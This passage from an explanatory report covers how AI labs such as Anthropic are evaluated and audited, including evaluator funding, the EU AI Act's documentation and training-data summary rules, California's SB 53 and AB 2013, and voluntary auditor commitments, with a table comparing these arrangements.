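The labs also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it from inside, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A lab can also refuse access. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

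### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires much more technical detail than the labs publish. Since August 2025, companies that bring a new general-purpose model to the European market have had to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. It must cover the architecture, the number of parameters, the main design choices in training, the type and origin of the data, and the computing used. The officials have to protect trade secrets, so they can't publish what they read. Developers must also tell businesses that build a model into their own AI systems about its architecture and size, again with protection for trade secrets.

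The public gets a summary of the training data. Under the official template, developers are asked to name large public datasets and the internet domains that supplied the most text and other content, generally the top 10%. They don't have to list individual works or name the publishers they paid. They give the amount of text only as one of three ranges, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens and V4-Pro's 33 trillion would both be in that range. The owner of a large website can therefore check whether it is among the listed domains, but rivals learn little about the size of the training run.

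California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about safety and does not require developers to disclose architecture, training data or compute. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach. Developers must publish a report with each new model on matters such as its intended uses, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law lets developers redact trade secrets. A state agency receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and employees who report catastrophic dangers are protected.

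Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California's governor before he signed SB 53, had listed data acquisition among the areas where the public knew too little. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a general summary of their training data.

The table compares the arrangements already in use.

| Arrangement | Who sees the information | Architecture | Training data | Training compute |
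|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic | METR; the public gets the conclusions and unredacted evidence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, for METR |
| EU technical documentation | Officials who request it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU training-data summary | Everyone | No | Main sources and a broad size range | No |
| SB 53 | Everyone, with some reports only for the state | No | No | No |

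More outside auditors may follow. In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic wrote in mid-October that it was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. A promise to work with auditors leaves open whether they will see a model's architecture, data or compute, and what they may tell the public. If the companies keep the right to redact trade secrets, the auditors may be able to publish a verdict on a lab's safety but not the technical evidence behind it.
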